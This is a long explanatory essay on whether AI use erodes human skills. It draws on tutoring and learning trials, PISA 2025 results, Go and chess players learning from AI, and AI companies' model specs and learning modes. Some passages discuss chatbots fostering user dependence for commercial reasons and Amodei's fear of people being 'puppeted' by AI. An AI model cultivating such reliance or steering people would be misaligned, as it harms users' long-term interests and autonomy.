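Someone learning algebra could reasonably try a problem, ask AI for a hint when stuck, finish it, and do a similar one the next day without AI. No trial has tested that exact routine. How they do on the second problem is a better guide to what they learned than how much they feel they learned. Students at Middlebury who hadn't been allowed AI thought it would have raised their scores by about 25 percentage points, more than six times its actual effect.

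This takes longer than copying the answer, and few people would want to do it for every task. Delegating a whole task does little harm when a person doesn't need to learn it, can check the result some other way, and doesn't rely on the skill for other work. For example, a historian who has AI format a bibliography in a publisher's style loses some practice at formatting, but can still see whether the entries are right. Having AI read the sources would be a greater loss, because reading them is central to a historian's work.

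People may also lose no skill when they delegate work they could never have done themselves. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues, 2026), 331 software developers at Microsoft described what AI had newly allowed them to do, and about 37% described work that had been beyond their reach or impractical before. They had no skill to lose in much of this work, though they may have missed a chance to learn it.

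Choudhuri and colleagues warn that developers could become "hollow orchestrators", who direct AI and approve its output without understanding it well enough to judge it. They asked developers about their experience but didn't test their skills, so this is a concern about where the trend might lead. Still, it is a good reason not to delegate a task completely if mistakes would be serious and nobody else will check the work.

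Mental arithmetic, which Amodei mentions, is an example of a skill that other thinking depends on. The shopkeeper may not need it, as long as she would notice a total ten times too high. Her apprentice may have to practise some arithmetic to learn to notice such an error.

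## Could a whole population become less capable within a decade?

A whole population could become less capable within a decade, but no test of a whole population has yet shown that AI is causing this. Average scores in reading, maths and some kinds of reasoning have fallen in many rich countries, but most of those declines began before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. AI may have added to the latest falls in school results. If AI is stopping children from developing skills, though, most of the damage to adult averages would come after the ten years Kamath asked about.

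### From individuals to populations

Most experiments on relying on AI lasted minutes or weeks. Whether a whole country would show the same effect depends on how many people use AI for work they would otherwise learn from, how much each person loses, how long the loss lasts, and whether they get the practice some other way.

A rough calculation shows how much the number of users matters. In the Turkish trial, the chatbot that gave answers lowered exam scores by 0.2 standard deviations. If half of all pupils used AI that way in every subject and never caught up, the national average would fall by 0.1 standard deviations. That is about 10 points on PISA, an international school test with a standard deviation of about 100 points, or roughly half a year of schooling. If only one pupil in ten used it that way, the average would fall by about 2 points, which would be very hard to detect.

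In the member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that runs PISA, 46% of 15-year-old students use chatbots at least weekly "to help them learn", according to *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)*. The OECD's *Student school life and beyond* reports that only 14% never or almost never use them for schoolwork. But a student who asks for an explanation and one who copies the answer could both say that AI helps them learn, so we can't tell from these figures how many are skipping practice.

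It is even harder to know how long the losses last. A pupil who does badly on one topic may catch up when the class returns to it, or fall further behind because the next topic builds on it. There is little sign that other schoolwork is making up for the lost practice. Students reported spending 11% less time on homework in 2025 than in 2022, and more of them spent over an hour a day on social networks. They may be finishing their homework faster with AI, or their teachers may be setting less of it.

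### Intelligence tests and adult skills

For most of the twentieth century, average scores on intelligence tests rose by about 3 IQ points a decade in many countries. Psychologists call this the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it. Three points is 0.2 standard deviations, the same size as the harm in the Turkish trial, so a population's test scores can move that much in ten years.

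In some countries the rise in test scores later stopped or reversed. Norway tests nearly all its young men for military service, and in 2018 the economists Bratsberg and Rogeberg reported that scores rose for men born up to the mid-1970s, then fell for those born up to 1991. The men were tested at about 18 or 19, so the decline began in the 1990s. The researchers found the same rise and fall when they compared brothers, which suggests the cause was something in the men's surroundings rather than a change in which families were having children.

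In the United States, Dworak, Revelle and Condon (2023) found a more mixed pattern in online tests that about 394,000 adults took between 2006 and 2018. Scores fell for verbal reasoning and for spotting patterns, but rose for mentally rotating shapes. The participants were volunteers, so part of the change may reflect who chose to take the test. Chatbots can't have caused the declines in either country, because the testing ended years before chatbots were common.

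The OECD's Survey of Adult Skills tests people aged 16 to 65 in literacy, numeracy and problem-solving. Its second round, published in December 2024, covered about 160,000 people in 31 countries and economies. Literacy had risen significantly only in Finland and Denmark, and had stagnated or fallen elsewhere, since the first round roughly a decade earlier for most countries. Interviewers tested people in 2022 and 2023, around the time ChatGPT came out. That was too early for AI to have affected adults' reading much, so the results are a useful baseline for later comparisons.

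### What the PISA 2025 results show

PISA tests 15-year-olds in reading, maths and science. The OECD released the 2025 results on 8 September 2026, covering 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies. They were the first results since generative AI became widespread (The Star, *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns*, 2026). From 2015 to 2025, the average reading score in OECD countries fell by 28 points, which the OECD (2026) equates to about a year and a half of learning. The average maths score fell by 22 points.

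The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* shows that much of this happened before students had chatbots.

| Subject | Up to 2022 | 2022 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Falling since about 2012, including about 11 points from 2018 to 2022 | Down 14 points |
| Maths | Steady until 2018, then down 15 points | Down 9 points |
| Science | Falling slowly since 2009 | No significant change (down 3 points) |

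The 15-point fall in maths was a record, according to the OECD's *International launch of PISA 2025* (2026). Since then, the decline in maths has slowed from nearly 4 points a year to about 3, while the decline in reading has sped up from about 3 points a year to nearly 5. If AI were the main cause, it would have to be harming reading much more than science, although chatbots can do homework in both. But the pandemic disrupted schools before the 2022 tests, so one might have hoped that scores would recover by 2025. AI could be one reason they didn't.

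Another result fits the idea that AI is contributing. Students from better-off families, who tend to use AI more often, lost 20 points in reading between 2022 and 2025, while disadvantaged students lost only 4. But a comparison of four high-scoring countries shows no obvious link between AI use and falling scores, though four are too few to be conclusive. Students in Japan and Estonia use AI for schoolwork less than those in Korea and Singapore. Reading fell by 13 points in Japan and 12 in Estonia, compared with 15 in Korea and 8 in Singapore.

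Headlines focused instead on the finding that students who used AI for particular tasks, such as summarising texts or drafting, scored about 20 points lower in science than those who didn't, a gap of about a year of schooling. Non-users tended to come from poorer families, which makes their lead more surprising. But the OECD warns that the gap may reflect who uses AI and how, and its results suggest that AI didn't cause most of it. If using AI lowered each user's score by 20 points and half of students used it, the average science score should have fallen by about 10 points since 2022. It hardly changed, so either the harm is much smaller or something else raised scores by nearly as much.

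The scores also don't rise or fall steadily with use. Students who used AI for summarising and research between once a month and twice a week scored higher than both daily users and those who used it only once or twice a year. That would be odd if every use did harm. Students who used AI weekly for the broader purpose of helping them learn scored about the same as non-users.

The OECD attributes the decline in reading scores to less reading for pleasure, more time on digital devices, disrupted lessons and more absence from school. Its explanation doesn't include AI. The length of school closures during the pandemic explains little by itself, since reading scores fell by 21 points in Sweden, where schools stayed open during the peak period, and didn't change significantly in Costa Rica, where they closed for about 20 weeks.

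Some of the fall may also reflect less effort rather than less skill. PISA doesn't count towards students' grades, and in most countries students said they had tried less hard than in 2018 or 2022. On a set of simple reading questions, the share who gave fast, wrong answers rose from almost 7% in 2018 to 11% in 2025. (The OECD's overview puts the 2025 figure at 9%.) AI could encourage this impatience, and there was a hint of this in the fractions experiment, but short videos on phones could encourage it too. Andreas Schleicher, the OECD's education director, suspects that skimming social media has made complex texts harder for students, though he says "we cannot say for sure".

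### Why the effect on children would take longer to see

AI could reduce adults' skills fairly quickly, because a large part of the workforce can start using it at once. If millions of accountants or programmers stopped practising, their unassisted performance might fall within a few years. But the Survey of Adult Skills might not detect the decline, because it tests everyday reading and arithmetic rather than the ability to find mistakes in accounts or code.

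Children who never form a skill would take longer to show up in the data. The students who took PISA in 2025 were about 13 when ChatGPT came out, so they had learned to read and do arithmetic without it. K-12 Dive, an American education news site, reports that PISA is moving to a four-year cycle, which puts the next rounds in 2029 and 2033. Students tested in 2029 were about 9 when ChatGPT came out, and those tested in 2033 will be the first to have had chatbots around for their whole time at school.

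Adult averages would change even more slowly. By 2036, when Kamath's decade ends, children who were 5 or younger when ChatGPT came out will be at most 19. They will make up about four of the fifty year groups in the Survey of Adult Skills, or 8% of the people it covers. Even if AI had left them half a standard deviation behind, which would be a disaster for them, the adult average would fall by only 0.04 standard deviations. A country could therefore raise a much less capable generation without its adult average changing much by 2036.

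### Possible gains where teachers are scarce

Kamath asked about humans "as a race", and most children don't live in rich countries. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 70% of 10-year-olds in low- and middle-income countries can't read and understand a simple text. AI can't take away a skill these children don't have, and it might help them learn to read.

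De Simone and colleagues tested this for the World Bank in Benin City, Nigeria, in June and July 2024. They invited first-year senior secondary students, typically aged 15, at nine state schools to join an after-school English programme, then chose participants by lottery from those who were interested. The programme offered twelve 90-minute sessions over six weeks. Pairs of students shared a computer and worked with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot then running on GPT-4. Teachers started each session with a prompt designed to make the chatbot tutor students rather than give them answers, and kept the students on task.

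On a pencil-and-paper test afterwards, students who had won a place scored 0.24 standard deviations higher in English than those who hadn't. The gain was 0.31 when questions about AI and digital skills were included. The students who had won a place also scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on their school's ordinary English exam, which covered the whole year's work. So they got better at working without the chatbot, including on material the programme hadn't taught.

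The estimate is uncertain, partly because only 64% of the students who won a place took the final test, and only 50% of those who lost the lottery did. The effect stayed positive when De Simone and colleagues checked how much this difference could matter, but leaving out the largest school cut the overall gain from 0.31 to 0.16. Students who lost the lottery got no extra sessions, so part of the winners' gain could have come from having up to 18 more hours of supervised English. The researchers doubt that the extra hours explain all of it, because large-group tutoring by people usually achieves little.

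The researchers equate the gain to between one and a half and two years of ordinary schooling in Nigeria, which reflects how little students there normally learn in a year as well as how much the programme helped. They also predict gains of 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations from a full year, but they assume that each extra session would help as much as the earlier ones did, which is a big assumption after only six weeks. They didn't test whether the gains lasted.

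A newer trial in Sierra Leone found a similar benefit in maths. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI, reports on 1,763 students in 48 classrooms. For eight weeks, the researchers asked teachers to use a tutoring feature of Gemini, Google's AI model, in half of their maths lessons. Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations more than in the other classes, though the p-value of 0.029 implies that the true gain could be from about 0.03 to 0.49. Google was testing its own product, but it had registered its plans in advance. Because teachers used Gemini during normal lessons, extra teaching time is less likely to explain the gain than it was in Nigeria. Teachers also changed how they worked, and Google DeepMind (2026) says many described becoming "facilitators" who moved around the room helping pairs of students.

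If gains like these lasted and spread, average skills across the world could rise even while skills in rich countries fell. Neither condition is certain. The Nigerian researchers chose schools with computer labs and still had frequent power cuts and internet failures. Students who were already doing well, and those from better-off families, gained the most.

### What data could detect an effect

To detect an effect on a population, researchers would need to give similar groups of people the same kind of test, taken without AI, over many years and record how those people use AI. PISA already tests students repeatedly, and its 2025 round included questions about AI use for the first time. If the 2029 round includes them again, researchers could check whether scores fell most in the countries where AI use grew most. They still couldn't track individual students, because each round tests different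 ones. The OECD also plans to publish the full results of a new assessment, Learning in the Digital World, in May 2027. It tests how well students solve problems with digital tools, so it is less suited to showing what they can do without them.

Comparing siblings could help to separate the effects of AI from those of other changes. In a country that tests most young men at 18, as Norway does, researchers could compare men who finished school before ChatGPT was released with younger brothers who used it as pupils. That would remove many differences between families, but not the effects of the pandemic or social media, which also affected the younger brothers at an earlier age.

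The most convincing evidence would come from a long trial in which some schools, chosen by lottery, introduced AI years later than others. In the trial at 19 universities, the comparison classes waited only a term, so the results can't show the effects of several years of AI. Schools might refuse to wait longer, and many of their students would use AI at home anyway. None of the studies described here has followed the same children for years with and without AI.

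## Will people still learn what AI does better?

People can learn things that AI does better, and chess and Go suggest that many will want to. Professional Go players made better moves after AI overtook them, and chess grandmasters have learned new ideas from a program far stronger than they are. But chess and Go players are rewarded for playing well without help, while most workers are rewarded for finished work, however they produce it. Amodei was right when he told Kamath that "you can still learn that thing", but he didn't say what would make the effort worthwhile, and his own advice in the interview gave young people a reason not to learn to code.

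### Purpose without being the best

Amodei makes the argument more fully in two essays. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagines a future in which AI has gone well and asks how people would find meaning in it. He thinks it "very likely a mistake" to believe that a task is meaningless because an AI could do it better. Most people aren't the best in the world at anything, he writes, and it doesn't seem to bother them much. He says he might spend a day trying to get faster at cycling up a mountain, and it doesn't matter to him that someone else is much faster.

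Amodei expects that people will still want accomplishment and even competition. They could spend years on something very difficult, as people do now when they start a research project or found a company, even if an AI could do it better and nobody would pay for it. He also suggests that hunter-gatherers might have thought our lives were empty because we don't hunt.

This is a reasonable argument that life could still have purpose, but it doesn't show that people would keep learning. Amodei thinks meaning comes mostly from relationships, and someone could be happy for decades swimming and talking to friends without learning algebra. People also find it easier to accept being outclassed when they lose nothing by it. An average accountant may not mind that better accountants exist, because she still has clients. Amodei recognises this difference, and says the economic question "actually seems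 more difficult" to him than the one about meaning.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 essay on the risks of AI, Amodei takes the same view of purpose but sounds less sure that things will work out. He calls finding purpose "a matter of attitude" and says people need to "break the link between the generation of economic value and self-worth". He adds that society has to make this change and might handle it badly.

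Breaking that link would spare people from feeling worthless when AI takes over their work. It could also weaken a motive for learning, since many people study hard to be useful and respected for it. So even if people can learn what AI does better, they may not want to or have reason to.

### Learning from a stronger player

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game in which two players compete for territory. Other programs stronger than any human soon followed. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) looked at what happened to human play afterward.

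They analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. For each one, a superhuman program called KataGo chose its own move, and the researchers compared the chance of winning after KataGo's move with the chance after the human's. If KataGo's move gave a 55% chance and the human's gave 52%, the human's move scored 97 out of 100.

The quality of play barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory. In the researchers' statistical model, most moves improved by about 0.6 points, and the first move in each game that departed from all earlier recorded games improved by about 1.1 points. Each player makes about 30 of the first 60 moves, so these small gains add up.

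Memorising AI's moves might explain some of the players' improvement, but it can't explain all of it. When Shin and colleagues left out the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice, they found a similar improvement in the rest. Play also improved between moves 21 and 50, by which point almost every game has reached a sequence that nobody has played before. Players also responded better when an opponent had just departed from the moves AI would have made.

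The study has no comparison group of professionals without access to AI, so it can't prove that AI caused the change, although the timing makes that likely. Professionals play their official games without AI's help, so their unassisted play improved even though AI was already much better at the game, which is the opposite of deskilling.

Chess grandmasters have also learned ideas that may be new to people. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut and colleagues looked for such ideas inside AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They compared its network's activity for the line of play it chose with its activity for the lines it rejected. They treated a consistent difference as a possible idea, and kept it only if an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples and it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human ones.

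Four grandmasters, three of them rated above 2700, then tried puzzles based on three or four of these ideas. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and attempted new puzzles based on the same ideas. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before the lesson | Correct after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

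Each grandmaster had only 12 or 16 puzzles per round, so these percentages represent 13 correct answers out of 52 before the lesson and 24 after it. The fourth grandmaster improved by one puzzle. Nobody tried the new puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions first, so some of the gain could have come from practice or from easier puzzles.

The grandmasters' comments make it more believable that they learned something. In one plan, AlphaZero gave up its queen, the most valuable piece, for a knight and a bishop, and then developed its other pieces. In another, it pushed a pawn near its own king, which a grandmaster called "not natural". The grandmaster who studied the idea behind these plans solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

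The players did not learn every idea. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but missed the right move in a related puzzle afterward. The players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one, perhaps because they trusted strategies they already knew.

### Wanting to play anyway

Chess also suggests that people will want to practise things that machines do better. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In December 2022, Chess.com announced that it had 100 million members. That figure counts accounts rather than regular players, and many people joined during the pandemic or after watching the television series *The Queen's Gambit*, but people clearly stayed interested in chess after computers got better at it.

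Lee's experience was less encouraging. Shin and colleagues quote him as saying after his defeat that "AlphaGo made me realize that I must study Go more". But he retired in 2019, and told the South Korean news agency Yonhap that even if he became number one, there was an entity that could not be defeated. Amodei's point that most people aren't the best at anything doesn't help someone who plays to be the best. Few people are in that position, but some of them push a field forward.

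Games are also a favourable case for the claim that people will keep learning. Adults who find chess boring can stop, and nobody treats that as a failure of education. Learning to read well or write a clear argument takes years, and children often do it because adults make them. Students put up with difficult courses partly because they want a qualification or a job. We can infer little from chess's millions of players about whether everyone else would learn fractions without those pressures.

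The rules also affect whether people have a reason to learn. Chess tournaments ban computer help during play, and spectators want to watch people compete. Go professionals likewise had a strong incentive to improve their unassisted play. In most offices, though, an employer who needs a sales forecast by Friday pays for the forecast, and someone who spends Thursday learning to make one without AI may just look slow. Many workers therefore have an incentive to improve only their performance with AI.

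### Coding and the last 5%

For people who learn in order to earn a living, Amodei's career advice conflicts with his reassurance. In The Singju Post's transcript, he tells Kamath that "coding is going away first", and that AI will later do the rest of software engineering. Someone deciding whether to spend several years learning to program could reasonably take that as advice not to bother.

His remark about doing the last 5% of a task is an argument for the other side. If AI does a share *s* of each task and its part takes no time, a person can complete 1/(1 − *s*) times as many tasks. That gives the 20-fold gain he described when AI does 95%, and a 100-fold gain when it does 99%.

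By this formula, people should be even better off at 99%, yet Amodei said this is when "it becomes harder". He didn't explain why, but the likely problem is demand. If one programmer can do the work of 100, employers would have to want 100 times as much software to keep every programmer busy. The formula also leaves out the time people spend checking AI's work, which could make the real gain much smaller.

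*The Adolescence of Technology* gives more reasons to doubt that the last 5% will remain. Amodei describes how machines first made farmers more productive, then did almost all the work, and people moved to factory jobs. He says AI could follow the same course, but he "would bet pretty strongly against it".

One of his reasons is that AI companies look for tasks their models do badly and train the next models on them, often removing a weakness within months. A student could therefore spend a four-year degree preparing for work that AI can do well by graduation. Another reason is that AI covers so many kinds of mental work. Entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and law call for similar general abilities, so a graduate who can't find work in one of these fields can usually try another. That would no longer help if AI took over beginners' work in all three.

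Economists would reply that people can still find work through *comparative advantage*. Even if AI is better at everything, it may be more productive to have people do the tasks where AI's lead is smallest and use AI for the rest. Amodei relied on this idea in the interview, but the essay says it "starts to break down" if AI is thousands of times more productive than people. At that point, the small cost of dealing with a person could outweigh what the person adds, and wages could be very low even for people who still had work.

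Until then, people have good reason to learn the parts of a job that AI already does. Someone responsible for the last 5% of a program may need to understand the other 95% to know whether it works. Anthropic's engineers had this worry about supervising Claude. But that understanding takes years to build, and an employer may not want to pay beginners to write code that AI could write faster.

### Choosing another subject

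Students who expect AI to take over coding may decide to study something else. But a fall in the number of computing students would be hard to interpret.

Students would react much the same way if jobs were scarce because technology companies had overhired a few years earlier. Some might switch to related degrees, such as data science, which enrolment figures might count separately. Stricter visa rules could also keep foreign students away.

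A fall in computing enrollment, even one caused by AI, would suggest that people choose what to learn partly by what they expect to get from it. It wouldn't show that they had stopped wanting to learn. A student who picks nursing over computing isn't becoming stupider, and someone can learn to program without a degree. But if AI reduced the rewards in most subjects at once, as Amodei's essay suggests it could, people might have no obvious subject to switch to.

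### Staying in charge

Some paid work might remain for people even then. *What will remain for people to do* argues that customers may prefer a human for some tasks, and that people may insist on human judgment in moral decisions. These preferences would protect some jobs, but not necessarily the skills behind them. For example, a court could keep a human judge who falls into cognitive surrender and signs whatever an AI system drafts.

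Amodei describes a more extreme form of dependence in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He worries that people could end up "puppeted" by AI that watches everything they do and tells them exactly what to do and say. They might have a "good" life, he writes, but one without freedom or "any pride of accomplishment". Someone who lived this way might make excellent decisions but not know how to make them without the AI.

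This warning is much more specific than the one he gave Kamath a month later. It also suggests that "carelessly" describes the danger too narrowly. Amodei says such harms could come from "normal business incentives and nominally consensual transactions". People might accept a little more guidance each year because it helped them, and companies might provide it because customers liked it. He thinks part of the answer is to train AI to care about users' long-term interests. This is one purpose of Claude's constitution, the document that describes how Anthropic wants its model to behave.

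In November 2026, Amodei had to answer a related charge about his own views. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios that many people at Anthropic thought humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. Critics told Axios that this could lead people to give up their free will.

Amodei replied the same day, 25 November, in a long post on X. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) reports that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to "surrender human free will". Amodei wrote that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination, and that AI should remain subject to democratic processes.

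In the post, Amodei distinguished governing from particular tasks. Constantin (2026) reported in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Amodei called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had a "mixed" view of letting it drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software end to end. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei thought giving AI more freedom in such cases was often "clearly desirable" and would save many lives. Amodei also accepted that it might make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI to limit job disruption.

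The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei hadn't addressed his earlier remarks. In a New York Times interview in February, he said that people would want AI to take over decisions in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". In late 2024, he predicted that AI systems would be "the leaders" and order humans around.

The second remark sounds worse out of context. Mills explains that Amodei was talking about research laboratories, where AI might take over the professor's role and direct the people who now work as graduate students. Neither remark necessarily contradicts the post, because driving a car or running a laboratory isn't the same as governing a country. Mills also reports Amodei's view that people will often want to "stay in charge", even where AI would decide better.

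However, the distinction does little to protect people's skills. A country could leave every vote and every law to humans while AI did nearly all the work that taught them how things function. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within five to 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. Voters and officials would then have little idea when to use their right to overrule AI.

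This may be the best reason to keep learning what AI does better, because it holds even if AI is always right about the technical details and nobody pays people for their knowledge. But a single voter's understanding almost never changes the result of an election, so a voter with a free evening has little reason to spend it learning how AI runs the power grid, even though everyone would be safer if enough people did.

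## What are AI companies, schools and employers doing to prevent it?

AI companies have told their models to consider whether a person wants to learn, and have built modes that offer hints before answers. But users mostly have to ask for that kind of help. Some universities now rely more on supervised assessment, and a leading computer science conference requires authors to explain their papers on video. Employers seem to have done the least, although their deadlines make it tempting to hand work to AI.

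### What the companies tell their models

Anthropic published the current version of Claude's constitution on 21 January 2026, about a month before the interview. The company uses the document in training and treats it as the final authority on how Claude should behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that Claude should not try to foster "excessive engagement or reliance on itself" when this isn't in a person's genuine interest.

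Anthropic's test is whether the person would, on reflection, endorse relying on Claude. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, so Claude can simply write it. That changes if the person has said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that relying on it is bad for them.

This fits the evidence on learning fairly well, because it depends on whether someone needs the skill rather than on how often they use AI. But Claude often can't tell whether they need it. If the shopkeeper's apprentice says she is studying for a numeracy test, Claude should help her do the sum herself, but if she types only the sum, her message looks the same as the shopkeeper's.

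When it is unclear whether a user wants to learn or just wants the answer, Claude will probably give the answer. Askell and colleagues warn it against being paternalistic and against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants. They also write that Anthropic never considers unhelpfulness automatically safe. Most adults would probably prefer to get the answer, since few people want a lesson every time they ask for a formula. But this approach gives the least protection to users who never think to mention that they are learning.

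Many of those people are children. Anthropic requires users of its own Claude app to be over 18, but younger people may still use Claude through other companies' products. Those companies can change many of Claude's default behaviours within Anthropic's rules, so a homework app could have Claude either give solutions or withhold them.

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI organises its guidance around five values, including human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves".

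OpenAI's revised Model Spec adds guidance on supporting people's own understanding and decisions. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's example of someone about to send an angry email. The model can point out that the person might regret it, but should not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have made.

OpenAI and Anthropic both appeal to what a person would want on reflection, but neither lets the model act on its guess about that. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers and give the model little help with hard cases. The angry email is a fairly easy case, because a brief warning hardly inconveniences the sender. A pupil who wants a finished essay an hour before the deadline is harder to help, because the useful response may make the essay late.

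The pupil may also be able to turn the guidance off. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. That respects an adult's choice to get a quick answer, but it gives much the same choice to a 14-year-old who wants to skip the work.

Neither document is evidence of what the models actually do. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to the constitution, and OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that people can only find out how well the models comply by using them. For skills, that would mean checking how often a model coaches people who say they are learning, and whether the coaching improves what they can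 do alone.

### Learning modes

AI companies' most visible product for learners is the learning mode, which breaks a problem into steps and asks the user questions instead of going straight to a finished answer. Anthropic introduced one for universities in April 2025 and later opened it to other users. OpenAI followed with Study Mode in ChatGPT in July 2025, and Google with Guided Learning in Gemini about a week later.

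Anthropic also built two modes for Claude Code, its coding agent. In Explanatory mode, the agent explains its choices as it writes the program. In Learning mode, it also leaves some of the code for the user to write. Learning mode is closer to what the evidence supports, because users have to attempt part of the work themselves.

At launch, users had to choose these modes themselves and could return to ordinary answers at any time. OpenAI gave parents and schools no way to lock Study Mode on. The modes therefore help people who already want to learn and have the patience for it, but someone who wants to copy an answer can ignore them.

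It is hard to say how much the modes matter. In its summary of the Trio experiment, Anthropic recommends Claude Code's two modes and ChatGPT's Study Mode to people who want to learn, but it doesn't say how many people use them or report any test of their effect. Even if the companies published usage figures and users' marks, comparing those marks with other students' would be unreliable, because students who turn on a learning mode are probably more motivated than those who don't.

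The tutoring trials described earlier are encouraging, but adults made the important choices. Researchers decided which classes in the Turkish school got the chatbot that gave hints, and teachers in Sierra Leone decided when their pupils would use Gemini's tutoring feature. The results support schools setting up an AI tutor and building lessons around it, but they are much weaker evidence for an optional tutoring mode that a tired student at home can choose not to turn on.

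The companies could fill this gap fairly easily. They could turn on a learning mode by default for a random half of the student accounts at schools that agreed to take part, count how many students switched it off, and compare the two halves on an exam taken without AI. That would show whether the default, which the companies choose, affects how well students do without AI.

### Who gains from reliance?

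A company that charges for AI has a reason to want people to rely on it, because someone who can no longer write a report without a chatbot is unlikely to cancel their subscription. Askell and colleagues write that Claude is central to Anthropic's commercial success, which is central to its mission. They also say that it is easy to build technology that serves people's short-term interests "to their long-term detriment", and that Anthropic doesn't want Claude to be like that.

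An AI company's financial incentive to give students hints instead of answers depends partly on how it charges. A student who works through a problem with hints sends more messages than one who copies the answer. The company earns more from those messages if the student pays by usage, but it bears the extra cost if the student pays a flat monthly fee. The stronger reason to encourage reliance is that dependent customers keep paying for years.

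A company could make a chatbot that harms its users' skills without intending to. Suppose it tests two versions and keeps the one that users rate more highly. Users may well prefer the one that answers faster and asks less of them. If they didn't notice any harm to their skills, as the students in the Turkish trial didn't, their ratings wouldn't reflect it.

Anthropic published the Trio experiment, which counts somewhat in its favour because a company bent on hiding the problem wouldn't have done so. But the assistant in the experiment ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, so the finding concerned Anthropic's kind of product rather than Claude itself. Publishing it also required much less of the company than changing how Claude responds by default would.

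Competition makes such a change harder. If one company's chatbot withheld answers from students, they could switch to a rival's. The first company would lose users, and the students would learn no more than before. A pupil whose classmates all hand in AI-written essays faces the same problem. This is a reason for schools or governments to set some rules that apply to every company.

### How other AI leaders answer the question

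Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave an answer similar to Amodei's at the India AI Impact Summit the same month. He emphasized how individuals use AI more than Amodei did, who named companies first, then individuals and society. Both men run or helped to build companies that sell AI, so placing the responsibility on users is more convenient for them. The answer may still be right, since people use the same tool very differently.

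Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, is more optimistic. In a CNN interview in July 2025, he said that he used AI every day and thought it was improving his cognitive skills, because he asked it to teach him things rather than to think for him. That is a sensible habit. But AI users often overestimate their own skills, and Huang's company sells the chips that most AI models run on.

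Huang also has unusual freedom to decide how he works. As the head of a company, he can spend an hour having a chatbot explain a new field without anyone asking why his work is late, but a junior employee who does the same may have to justify it.

### An engineer's warning about "cognitive surrender"

In early November 2026, Addy Osmani, an engineer on Anthropic's Claude Code team, published an essay on how to keep thinking critically when AI agents do the work. He supports using agents and often runs several at once, but TechRadar's *'Skills you stop exercising are going to go away'* quotes him as writing that "nothing in my day-to-day forces critical thinking on me" any more.

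*Anthropic工程师警告：AI越强，人类越容易陷入“认知投降”* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes an Anthropic engineer's account of three stages. In the first, cognitive offloading, people still take responsibility for the result. In the second, which he calls deferral, they stop checking AI's output and start building on it. The third is cognitive surrender.

Osmani thinks people drift from one stage to the next. They might read an agent's first report carefully, skim the second, and look only at the outline of the third. He argues that better models make this worse, because people find it harder to stay alert when they rarely see an obvious mistake. If he is right, people would check less as AI improves, but each skipped check would be less likely to matter, until an error went unnoticed because nobody was still able to spot it.

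Osmani had made part of this argument in May, in *Cognitive Surrender* (2026). He cited Shaw and Nave's experiments, in which people became more confident when they had AI, even though half of its answers were deliberately wrong. People who feel surer than usual have little reason to check, so telling them to check when they feel unsure may not help much.

Osmani's advice is mostly about personal habits. In *Agentic Skill Decay* (2026), he says that if he were new to software, he would form a hypothesis before prompting an agent, read its changes to the code, predict what might fail, and occasionally work through a problem by hand. In the November essay, he also suggests looking for evidence that an AI's conclusion is wrong. These habits resemble the solo work that was associated with better learning in the logic-puzzle experiment, but nobody has tested them as a routine for professionals.

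Osmani is less certain about the larger question Kamath put to Amodei. In *Addy Osmani, ingeniero antropológico, avisa del peligro de la "rendición cognitiva"*, Delgado (2026) quotes him as saying it isn't clear whether AI is making us dumber or changing the way we think.

### When deadlines reward delegation

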